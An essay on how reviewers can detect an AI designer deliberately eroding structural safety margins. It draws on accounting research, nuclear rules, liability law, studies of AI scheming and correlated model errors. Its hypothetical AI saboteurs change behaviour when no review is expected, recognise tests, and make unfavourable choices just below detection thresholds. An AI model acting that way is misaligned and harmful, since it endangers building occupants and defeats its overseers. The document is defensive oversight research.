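Accounting researchers have long known that unusually many firms report profits just above zero and unusually few report small losses. This pattern suggests that managers adjust earnings to avoid reporting small losses, but Roychowdhury writes in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* that researchers had only limited success in finding further evidence of this.

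If a manager inflates this year's profit by underestimating a cost, the cost has to appear later. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) compares firms that met the forecast for their fourth-quarter earnings per share, or beat it by one cent, with firms that missed it by one or two cents. Profits were less lasting at the firms that met or just beat the forecast, and higher accrued costs later on explained the difference. This is much better evidence of manipulation than the bunching alone.

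In a finished design, bunching just below a utilisation ratio of 1.0 is weaker evidence still, because optimisation pushes parts towards that region and the designer will have changed any part that came out above 1.0. Earlier versions are more useful because they can show how each part came to meet the limit. Suppose they show 50 parts that narrowly failed at first and 50 that narrowly passed. If the designer later adopted a more favourable assumption for 40 of the parts that failed but only five of those that passed, the designer was probably using the assumptions to get parts through the check.

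Even so, a designer in a hurry would do the same. Bunching would be more suspicious where staying close to the minimum saved nothing, as with the small end plate in the steel frame.

#### Changing the brief

A reviewer can give an AI system the same brief many times and change only one detail. For example, half of the briefs might state that an independent team will recheck every calculation, and the other half that no further review will take place. This test is much easier to run on an AI system than on a human designer, who would soon notice the repetition.

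Suppose the utilisation ratio of a particular beam varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reviewer would need about 44 runs of each brief to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.03, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Software can easily repeat a brief that many times, though it would be impractical to ask human designers to do so.

The reviewer can vary the stated use in the same way, for instance by calling a building a clinic in some briefs and an office in others. The loads and safety class have to stay the same in both, because codes often require different values for different uses. A smaller margin for the clinic would be hard to defend, whereas a smaller margin when the system expected no review might just be the result of less careful work.

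Some models seem able to recognise when they are being tested. Such a model can behave the same way under every brief, so finding no difference between briefs would be only weak evidence against deliberate bias. Basing the briefs on real projects should make the test harder to recognise.

### What a positive result is worth

Sabotage can remain unlikely even after a good test flags a design. Suppose 1% of designs are sabotaged, which would be a very high rate, and a suspicious pattern appears in 50% of sabotaged designs but only 5% of the others, making it ten times more likely under sabotage. Among 10,000 designs, the pattern would appear in 50 of the 100 sabotaged ones and 495 of the other 9,900. The chance that a design with the pattern was sabotaged would therefore be 50 in 545, or about 9%.

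The table repeats the calculation for other rates of sabotage, known as *base rates*, and other likelihood ratios.

| Base rate of sabotage | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 1% |

A likelihood ratio of 10 is probably optimistic, since the accounting tests stayed below 4 after decades of research. Nobody has measured the ratio for engineering designs, because there is no collection of designs known to be sabotaged to test on.

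Combining several signs can strengthen the evidence. Two signs with likelihood ratios of ten each would give a combined ratio of 100, but only if they are independent among honest designs and among sabotaged ones. Aggressive but honest weight-saving might easily produce both bunching and a lopsided count, so the second sign would add little to the first.

A weak test can still help decide where to look. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) explains that regulators can't investigate every firm a model flags, so they prefer to start with the few that look most likely to be fraudulent. The researchers writing there therefore judged models by the top 1% of their rankings. Beneish and Vorst found several models worthwhile for regulators, partly because regulators can open only a limited number of investigations, which limits the cost of false alarms. A client that receives thousands of AI-produced designs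 could similarly check the 1% with the most lopsided choices more closely. Nearly all of those designs would be free of sabotage, but some would probably have lost margin they needed.

### Many tests, linked choices and a designer that knows the test

The more tests a reviewer runs, the more likely an honest design is to fail one. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest design has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Lowering the rate for each test to 0.25% brings the total back to about 5%, but the reviewer would then need 17 out of 20 choices favoring a thinner margin, rather than 16, to raise an alarm, and would miss more genuine cases. It may be better to choose one or two tests in advance and then check whether any pattern they reveal recurs in the designer's next few projects.

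Design choices are also rarely independent. A decision to use the lowest recommended values throughout might settle four choices at once. If 20 choices come from five decisions that settle four each, then 16 out of 20 choices favoring thinner margins amounts to only four out of five decisions, and an even-handed designer would favor thinner margins at least that often about 19% of the time. The reviewer should therefore group choices that share a cause and count the groups. A single design may never contain enough groups to provide sufficient evidence. Several designs from the same source would provide more, unless they all follow the same standing instruction.

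These tests are no use against a designer that needs only one choice to erode the safety margin, such as ignoring an off-centre pull on the tank's rod. Recalculating the design with a conservative option for every choice is a better way to find that kind of weakness.

A designer that knows about the tests can avoid the patterns, which is the hardest objection to answer, but avoiding them limits how much safety margin it can remove. As calculated earlier, 20 unfavourable choices of 4% each raise the true ratio of demand to capacity by 119%. If the reviewer investigates every design with 15 or more unfavourable choices, a saboteur trying to avoid investigation can make only 14. The other six have to favour safety, so the net effect is that of eight unfavourable choices, which raise the ratio by 37%.

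That is still a serious loss, and real choices differ in how much they affect capacity, so a count alone would be a poor limit. If the reviewer also limits the combined effect on capacity, the saboteur has to put real strength back into the design to stay within that limit.

Managers can raise this year's profit by adjusting an estimate or by spending less on advertising, but Gerakos and colleagues assume in their model that cutting advertising reduces the firm's future sales. Similarly, an AI designer could reduce a safety margin by making the members thinner instead of using favourable assumptions, but this would raise the utilisation ratios, which an ordinary check would show.

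Avoiding the other patterns would also make sabotage less effective or easier to detect. To hide a concentration of weak critical parts, a saboteur would have to leave some of those parts alone or weaken many others, increasing the total loss of margin. To pass the test with different briefs, it would have to treat every product alike, either sparing the one it wanted to fail or weakening all of them and giving reviewers many more chances to notice.

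## Must reviewers establish intent?

A reviewer who finds that a design has lost safety margin must decide whether to accept the design and what to do about its designer. Motive matters much more to the decision about the designer.

### Why motive shouldn't decide acceptance

The tank's 24 mm rod reaches its limit when the pull is 0.8 mm off centre. If the end connections can't keep the pull closer to the centre than that, the rod has to be thicker, whether the designer overlooked the problem or ignored it on purpose.

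Motive is also much harder to establish than weakness. In the last section's example, a design with a pattern ten times more common in sabotaged designs had only a 9% chance of being sabotaged, even with a very high base rate. A reviewer who needed proof of sabotage before rejecting anything would almost never reject a design, and construction might start while the investigation continued. An accusation should require stronger evidence than a rejection, because wrongly accusing an engineer can end a career, while wrongly rejecting a design usually means some extra steel and a few weeks' delay.

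### Defects and misconduct in nuclear rules

American nuclear regulation separates the duty to report a defect from the question of intent. Part 21 of the NRC's rules (eCFR, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, as of June 2026) requires companies that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities to report dangerous defects. Its main definition of a defect is a departure from the technical requirements of a purchase that could seriously reduce the protection of the public. The rule covers design and analysis as well as hardware. Neither the definition nor the list of what a report must contain mentions motive.

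The deadlines leave little time to investigate motive anyway. A company must evaluate a possible defect within 60 days of documenting it or send the NRC an interim report. After the evaluation, it has five working days to inform a director or senior officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and write to it within 30. For plants under construction, a related rule in the eCFR requires companies to report a serious breakdown in quality assurance that could have produced a defect, even if it didn't.

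A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to people. eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* (June 2026) defines misconduct as an intentional act or omission that the person knows would put a nuclear company in violation of the NRC's rules or its licence, or would violate a contract, procedure or company policy. The rule also prohibits knowingly submitting materially incomplete or inaccurate information. It doesn't require proof that the person wanted a failure, so it could cover someone who falsified calculations to win work, as Aneha did. Part 53, the newer rules for reactors, has the same wording, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

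| Case | Reportable defect? | Deliberate misconduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous honest error that breaks a requirement | Yes | No |
| Dangerous falsification that breaks a requirement | Yes | Yes |
| Falsification caught before delivery | Usually not | Yes |
| Weak choices that the code and contract permit | Possibly | Only if someone knowingly broke another rule or misled the reviewers |

The last row has "possibly" because two other definitions of a defect don't require a departure from the contract. One covers any circumstance that could contribute to exceeding a reactor's safety limits, and the other covers an error or omission in an approved standard design that could create a serious hazard.

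The NRC can also penalise a company without showing intent. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the NRC issued 12 violation notices with civil penalties in 2025, and that only two involved "willfulness", which includes careless disregard as well as deliberate misconduct. According to a vote sheet on its enforcement policy, the NRC would still treat a wilful violation very differently from one that a company found in good faith.

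Both rules could change soon. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would amend Part 50, which contains the misconduct rule, though it does not list Part 21. A schedule from HPS (2026), a radiation-safety society, lists Part 21 among the parts affected by a separate proposal for very small reactors. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the wider revision was still under way in November.

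### When the design meets the code

The last row of the table raises the main objection to ignoring motive. If a design meets every requirement, a reviewer may have no reason to reject it except a suspicion about the designer. Rules often protect applicants from rejection on that basis. Without them, a reviewer could reject honest work on a hunch. Under American aviation law (GPO, 2014), for example, an applicant who meets the conditions for one class of aircraft "is entitled to a type certificate", the approval of its design.

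But some rules let reviewers reject a design without finding a broken requirement or a motive. The general rule for type certificates, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the regulator to find that an aircraft meets the detailed requirements, or makes up for any shortfall, and also that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe". Contracts can provide similar grounds for rejection, as the requirement for a 20-year design life did at the Robin Rigg wind farms.

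Calling a design "unsafe" may not be enough when a reviewer's concern is that its reserve has fallen from 20% to 5%. A client can avoid the argument by setting a measurable requirement in advance, for example that the rod must still pass with the pull 1 mm off centre. The reviewer can then reject the 24 mm rod, which has a utilisation ratio of 1.06 in that condition, without accusing anyone.

### Requiring more margin from every AI design

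A client could instead demand extra margin from all AI-produced designs, for instance by capping the utilisation ratio at 0.80. This would treat every system alike and also protect against honest errors. However, the 24 mm rod already has a calculated ratio of 0.80, so the cap would not change it. Six unfavourable choices of 4% each would also use up the reserve, since 0.80 × 1.04⁶ is about 1.01.

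The cap would also raise the cost of designs made in good faith. A part at 0.80 has 25% more capacity than one at 1.0, which for a simple rod means 25% more steel. The client would have to define "AI-produced" and decide whether the cap applies to a design that an engineer drafted and an AI system revised. If AI systems turned out to make fewer mistakes than engineers, the extra margin would be hard to justify.

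Taking some of the choices away from the designer would be more effective. If the client specified the four cautious values from the single-design review (for the contents, diameter, rust and pull), the rod would have to be about 27 mm across, with 27% more steel than the 24 mm rod. If that is too cautious, the client can choose less severe values. The designer could still erode the margin through any choice the client forgot to fix.

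Some regulators, however, are moving to reduce conservatism. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the July proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", Power Magazine reported. Removing conservatism can be reasonable, but it leaves less spare margin to absorb a biased designer's choices.

### What a finding of intent would change

Intent affects where a reviewer should look next. Suppose an AI system has produced 200 designs for a client. If ten of them contain serious errors scattered at random, a random sample of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one of those ten. If the system has deliberately weakened only the most critical design, a random sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. A reviewer who suspects intent should therefore start with the designs whose failure would do the most harm.

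Possible intent also affects how to combine errors. If the designer may have been seeking failure, the reviewer should add the losses of safety margin directly instead of treating them as random errors that partly cancel.

If a system made a mistake with units, its developer can correct the cause and retest the system. Retesting is less reassuring if the system chose weak designs on purpose, because it might recognise the test and behave differently. The client may then have to stop using the system.

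None of these precautions requires proof of intent. A 9% chance of sabotage is too low to accuse anyone but may be high enough to justify rechecking a dam. Auditors act on signs of bias without having to find fraud first. A client can also stop using a system because its designs keep losing safety margin.

### Who is liable?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI systems lack human-like intentions, so a law that depends on intent might leave nobody liable for the harm these systems cause. They would hold the people and companies that design, train and use AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care. They also argue that replacing a human with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care.

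Under this approach, a developer that rewarded a model for using as little steel as possible could be liable for failing to foresee that the model would erode safety margins. An engineering firm that used the model's designs without checking their margins could also be liable. A court would not have to decide whether the model intended any failure.

Human intent would still matter if a user had asked for a weak design or someone had poisoned the training data. The nuclear misconduct rule applies only when a person knows about the violation. If an AI system made the weak design choices and nobody at the company knew, the rule would probably not apply, though the company would still have to report a dangerous defect.

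### Does it make sense to speak of an AI's intent?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) urges caution by comparing research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers at the time reported impressive examples, such as a chimp that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. When one of them recorded every interaction with a chimp called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

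Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some AI studies. In one, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model might have just played badly. An undersized beam could likewise be a mistake. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to compare scheming with more ordinary explanations, though they don't claim it is impossible, and to avoid words like "pretending" unless the evidence supports them.

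Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the idea of intent is useful because the law has never needed direct access to anyone's mind. In a 1954 American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking, but the court held him to what his words and conduct conveyed. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while still holding people responsible for that conduct.

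The two sides disagree more about vocabulary than about practice. Ayres and Balkin deny that AI systems have intentions, but they would have the law presume that these systems intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The word "intent" is useful to a design reviewer if it helps predict what the system will do in its next design.

Having to establish intent can be harmful if it determines what people report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) separates misbehaviour by AI models from bugs because bugs don't involve intentionally pursuing goals the developer didn't want. A model that had only learned to assume low loads might count as neither. Under a rule like Part 21, its developer would have to report any dangerous result without first establishing intent.

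### A test based on behaviour

A reviewer can test whether an AI system's choices change systematically with their effect on failure when the design code's requirements and the possible savings stay the same. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a similar way. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would stop preferring its action once another action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

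In the steel frame example, the weight saved by the small end plate corresponds to the insurance money. As in the last section's test, the reviewer can give the system the same brief with one detail changed and see whether it still chooses the small plate.

| Change to the brief | Designer saving weight | Designer seeking failure | Designer copying an old drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plate's weight no longer matters | Has no reason to choose the small plate | Still chooses it | Still chooses it |
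| A second plate could carry the whole load | Still chooses the small plate | Has less reason to choose it | Still chooses it |

Suppose the system chooses the small plate in 30 of 40 runs when the frame depends on that plate, but in only 14 of 40 when a second plate could carry the load. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. We would also expect a careful engineer to do the opposite and choose the small plate more often when it has a backup.

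The reviewer should write down the expected results beforehand and include a control, such as changing the colour of the paint. If the control shifts the choices just as much, the system is probably only sensitive to wording. Ward and colleagues give an example of how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger more obvious.

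When the reviewer has only a finished design, a measure from Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, may help. Their *intention-quotient* compares the probability of harm under the agent's choices, P, with the lowest and highest probabilities that other choices could have produced:

intention-quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

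A value near 1 means that the agent acted almost as if it were trying to cause the harm. They applied this measure to three simulated self-driving cars in a scenario where a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road. One car first scored 0.73, but its choices could barely have affected the outcome, so they drew no conclusion. After they varied conditions such as how slippery the road was, it scored about 0.85, which they counted as evidence of intent. Another car scored 0.14, which suggested no intent. The third stayed near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so they left it undecided.

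A designer honestly trying to save weight could also score highly if the reviewer compared its design with heavier ones, so the reviewer should compare it only with permitted designs of the same weight and cost. Suppose the failure probabilities of those designs range from 0.0002 to 0.0038, and the chosen design has a probability of 0.0035. Its quotient is 0.92, and saving weight can't explain why the designer passed over the stronger alternatives.

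A designer that didn't know about the stronger options would still get the same score, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal what the agent believed. Their case study also required choices that could change the probability of harm by at least 0.5, whereas here the range is only 0.0036. A reviewer would need a threshold suited to rare failures, and nobody has yet tested one on engineering designs.

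*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported AI incidents, tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error when the evidence is unclear. A reviewer can give a designer the same benefit of the doubt and still reject the design.

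## What can an independent redesign show?

To judge whether a design has lost margin, a reviewer needs to know how much margin a competent designer would normally leave. One way to find out is to commission a *reference design*, a second design made independently to the same requirements. Engineers differ so much in the margin they leave that a reviewer can rarely detect a modest loss from one comparison, but can detect it by comparing many designs from the same source with their reference designs.

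### Comparing two designs

The client should give the second designer the original requirements rather than the first designer's summary, which may understate a load or leave one out. The second designer then chooses their own assumptions and finishes before seeing the first design, because someone who has seen a 24 mm rod in the first design may find it hard to conclude that the tank needs a larger one.

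Each utilisation ratio depends on its designer's assumptions, so comparing the two directly can mislead. Suppose the first designer assumes that the tank's contents weigh 30 kN, makes no allowance for rust and chooses the 24 mm rod. The second assumes 36 kN, allows for half a millimetre of rust all round and chooses a 25 mm rod.

| Rod | Ratio on its own designer's assumptions | Ratio on the second designer's assumptions |
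|---|---|---|
| First design, 24 mm | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Reference design, 25 mm | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On paper the first design looks safer, although its rod has 8% less capacity. The reviewer should therefore check both rods under the same assumptions, then change the assumptions one at a time to see which matter most. The second design, used as the reference, isn't necessarily right, since its designer may have been too cautious or made a mistake.

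### How far honest engineers differ

In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) gave 16 Swedish structural engineers the same five-storey concrete building and asked them to calculate its loads and stability. Although the task was relatively well defined, the highest load anyone calculated for one column was three times the lowest, and the forces needed to keep the building stable varied even more. If each engineer had sized the column for their own load, the strongest version would have had about three times the capacity of the weakest.

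*The human factor in structural engineering*, a thesis on what appears to be the same exercise, reports that the results contained no gross errors. The engineers disagreed about the total load, but disagreed more about how it would be split among the columns. A reviewer should therefore compare totals for the whole building as well as individual columns, because a column with a low load in one design may have neighbours with high loads.

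The engineers also designed a roof spanning 68 metres. Most of them started from the architect's sketch and used the same type of software, and they arrived at trusses of the same general shape. Their estimates of the steel's weight still ranged from 20 to 50 tons.

A threefold range among 16 people corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 30%, if the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. These were early-stage designs, and finished designs should vary less, so the examples below assume a standard deviation of 15% for the capacities of honest designs. A client could measure the real figure for one kind of structure by giving many engineers the same brief. In *Variability in Professional Design*, Bürge and Schneider (1994) had 32 experienced engineers each analyse the same fairly simple structure and size its reinforcement.

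### One comparison against thirty

If the capacities of two honest designs each have a standard deviation of 15%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15% × √2, or about 21%. If erosion has removed 10% of the first design's capacity, the expected gap is only about half a standard deviation. Two honest designers would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 32% of the time. A test that flags only 5% of honest designs would catch about 12% of the eroded ones.

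Commissioning more redesigns of the same design barely helps. The average of many reference designs would be very stable, but the first design would still have the 15% variation expected without deliberate erosion, so z could never exceed 0.67.

Averaging over many designs from the same source works much better. If a client has 30 designs from one AI system and commissions a redesign of each, the average gap has a standard deviation of 21% ÷ √30, or about 3.9%. A 10% erosion then gives a z of about 2.6. Chance alone would produce a z that high about once in 200 times.

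The next table gives the number of designs, each with its own redesign, that a client would need for an 80% chance of detecting erosion at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Honest variation between designs | 5% erosion | 10% erosion | 20% erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 15% | 112 | 28 | 7 |
| 30% | 446 | 112 | 28 |

A very large shortfall can show up in one check, as it did when NIST had the design of Champlain Towers South recalculated.

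Averaging works poorly if the erosion affects only a few designs. If one design in ten has lost 10% of its capacity, the average loss is 1%, and detecting it would take about 2,800 pairs. The client should therefore also separately analyse the designs whose failure would do the most harm.

A clear result also doesn't establish the cause. Averaging evens out chance differences between designs but not differences in firms' habits, and some firms honestly design lighter than others. If firms' habits commonly lead to differences of 10%, an average gap of 10% is not unusual. The client can use several redesigners and have them redesign work from sources it trusts as well. If the AI system's designs are also lighter than the trusted designs, one redesigner's habits can't explain the gap.

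### Should the designers agree their assumptions first?

According to the table, halving the honest variation cuts the number of designs needed to about a quarter. Designers vary less if they agree on the loads before they start, so agreeing on them first could save money.

But the comparison then can't reveal any erosion in the agreed loads. If both designers must assume that the tank's contents weigh 30 kN, neither will allow for the sludge, and their rods will match.

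The client can avoid this by asking the second designer for two results, first one worked from the requirements alone, then one that repeats the calculation with the first designer's loads. Any gap between the two designs that disappears in the second calculation came from the loads, and any that remains came from the structural model or the sizing. Fröderberg and Thelandersson similarly separate the uncertainty that engineers introduce in the loads from the uncertainty they introduce in the structural model.

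### Do separate designers make the same mistakes?

The calculations so far assume that the two designers' errors are independent, but designers can share a mistake, as those who relied on J101 did.

The classic test of this assumption comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method is much more reliable than a single program if the versions rarely fail together.

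In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals come from a threatening missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

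Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. In each of two cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180°. Students at different universities had faults in common, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

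Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper concludes that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but it doesn't call the method useless.

### When both designers are AI models

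Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and collected 48 working programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

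Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single program had caused more than half of the failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote one bad one. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Redesign by a second AI model should likewise expose unusual mistakes well but often miss common ones.

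Using a different model for the redesign helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs from different models achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote them all. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so asking the same model to redesign in a different way is a weak substitute for using a different designer.

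Using a model from a different supplier does not guarantee independence either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

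Other fields show similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98% of the questions at least one model was right. Design reviewers therefore have reason to investigate disagreements between models before accepting the majority answer.

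*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is closer to the problem of assumed loads because it deals with numerical estimates. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

None of these studies covers engineering design, and several used models that newer ones have replaced. If two AI designers' errors did have a correlation of 0.77, they would tend to be wrong in the same direction. When neither designer was deliberately eroding the margin, the gap between their designs would then vary by only about 10%, compared with 21% if their errors were independent. Whether this helps the reviewer depends on where the erosion comes from.

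| Source of the erosion | Loss in first design | Loss in redesign | Average gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's hostile instructions to the first system | 10% | 0% | 10% | 7 |
| Training that taught both models to favour low loads | 10% | 8% | 2% | 160 |

If the erosion comes from the first system's instructions, a fresh copy of the same model with a clean brief makes an excellent reference designer, because it shares the system's habits but not its instructions. If the erosion comes from the model itself, even a client with 160 pairs of designs would see a loss of only 2%. A reviewer worried about the model itself therefore needs a redesign by an engineer, or at least by a model with a different history.

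The same caution applies to using one AI model to grade another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company.

### Cheaper alternatives to a full redesign

A full redesign can cost about as much as the original design, so few clients would pay for 28 of them. They could instead redesign only a sample of the parts or do a simple hand calculation. For a column in a five-storey building, they might multiply the area it supports on each floor by the factored load and the number of floors: 36 m² × 12 kN/m² × 5 = 2,160 kN.

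The table compares the three options for detecting a 10% erosion spread evenly through every design from one source. It assumes that each design has 200 parts, that the gap varies from part to part with a standard deviation of 20%, and that hand calculations vary by 25% instead of 15%. The hours are invented for illustration.

| Method | Hours per design | Honest variation in the gap | Designs needed | Total hours |
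|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full redesign | 400 | 21% | 28 | 11,200 |
| Redesign of 20 parts | 60 | 22% | 29 | 1,740 |
| Hand calculation | 4 | 29% | 53 | 212 |

A hand calculation is the least accurate method, but it is by far the cheapest way to detect a general bias because a client can afford to repeat it often. It doesn't depend on the designer's software. Hand methods often err on the cautious side, so the client should apply the same method to designs it trusts and compare the results.

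Hand calculations usually cover only the main members and loads, so they can miss a weak connection. Redesigning a sample of parts can reveal a weak connection, but only if the sample includes it. If five of a design's 200 parts are weak, a random sample of 20 has a 41% chance of including at least one. The client can improve the odds by always including the parts whose failure would be worst and choosing the rest at random after the designer has delivered the work.

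A client building a single dam or hospital has no long series of designs to average. A full redesign may still be worth the money, mainly because it gives engineers a list of specific disagreements to settle one by one. It can also reveal a load that the first designer left out.

### Existing duties to check independently

Some countries already require independent checks, though these are usually not blind redesigns. Germany has officially recognised checking engineers (*Prüfingenieure*). Rules from the Bauministerkonferenz, the conference of state building ministers, require them to work impartially. In Bavaria, they act on behalf of the building authority, so they depend less on the designer's goodwill than the private companies that checked Aneha's designs did.

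The German checker examines the structural calculations that the designer has submitted. A checker may also do separate calculations, but starting from the designer's makes it easier to accept the designer's assumptions. Like Japan's second structural review, the German check is meant to establish that the building meets the rules, so a design that has lost all its discretionary margin can still pass.

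British road bridges fall into categories from 0 to 3. According to *Design Check Liability*, an article on the legal position of checkers, Category 3 covers complex structures, such as moving bridges and spans over 50 metres. For these structures, the checker must come from outside the designer's organisation.

National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since replaced) told designers to agree the design criteria with the checker before submitting them for approval. This should expose disagreements early, while they are easy to resolve, but it also means that the designer's and checker's calculations can use the same mistaken load.

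A client could make either kind of check more like a redesign at little extra cost. Before opening the designer's calculations, the checker would write down the loads they would assume and the sizes they would choose for the main members. The client would keep these figures for every project, and after a few dozen it could see whether one designer's work was consistently lighter than the checkers expected.

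## What would a declared record of every margin add?

An independent redesign can show that a design is unusually light, but the reviewer then has to work out which of the first designer's choices made it so. That would be much easier if the designer had recorded those choices. A *margin ledger* lists every margin in a design, with its size, the reason for it and each change to it. A client can combine it with a *conservatism budget*, a total margin declared in advance, from which the designer must draw each reduction. American nuclear operators have kept a similar record for one safety calculation since 1988.

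### A sample entry

The tank's rod lost its sludge allowance because nobody had recorded why the load was 36 kN instead of 30 kN. With a ledger, the colleague who lowered the load would have found an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Weight of the tank's contents |
| Permitted range | 30 kN (data sheet) to 36 kN (with sludge) |
| Value taken | 36 kN |
| Reason | Sludge builds up at the bottom |
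| Effect on margin | Using 30 kN would lower the factored demand by 9 kN |
| Scenarios that use it | Full tank when new; full tank after 50 years of rust; full tank with an off-centre pull |

The colleague would then have had to explain what had happened to the sludge. The last row would also have listed the checks to repeat after any change.

At the declared load, the factored demand is 108 kN and the 25 mm rod's capacity is 135 kN. The client could declare the 27 kN difference as the budget and let the designer use up to 5 kN of it without asking. The 24 mm rod that replaced it has a capacity of 124 kN, so it would use 11 kN and need the client's approval. Changing the load to 30 kN would not restore 9 kN to the budget unless the client agreed that the sludge allowance was unnecessary.

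### How reactor operators report changes

If a cooling pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, an emergency system has to stop the fuel from overheating. The fuel sits in metal tubes called cladding, and the American rule, 10 CFR 50.46, limits the cladding's highest calculated temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Operators calculate this temperature with a computer model, and the rule requires them to estimate the effect of every change or error in the model or in how they apply it (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*).

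At least once a year, operators report any change or error that affects the temperature. If a change or error is significant, they have 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. A single change is significant if it moves the temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C). Smaller changes become significant when their absolute sizes add up to more than 50 °F, so a rise of 30 °F and a fall of 30 °F count as 60 °F. If a correction takes the result over a safety limit, the operator must also propose immediate steps to comply.

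Florida Power & Light's report for 2021, *10 CFR 50.46 Annual Reporting of Changes to, or Errors in Emergency* (2022), gives both a net and an absolute total for each reactor. The rises and falls in the table are calculated from those totals.

| Reactor and size of pipe break | Original result | Rises | Falls | Net change | Absolute total | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey Point 3 and 4, large | 2,152 °F | 26 °F | 54 °F | −28 °F | 80 °F | 2,124 °F |
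| St. Lucie 2, small | 2,057 °F | 57 °F | 336 °F | −279 °F | 393 °F | 1,778 °F |
| Point Beach 1, large | 1,975 °F | 210 °F | 0 °F | +210 °F | 210 °F | 2,185 °F |
| Point Beach 2, large | 1,810 °F | 294 °F | 46 °F | +248 °F | 340 °F | 2,058 °F |

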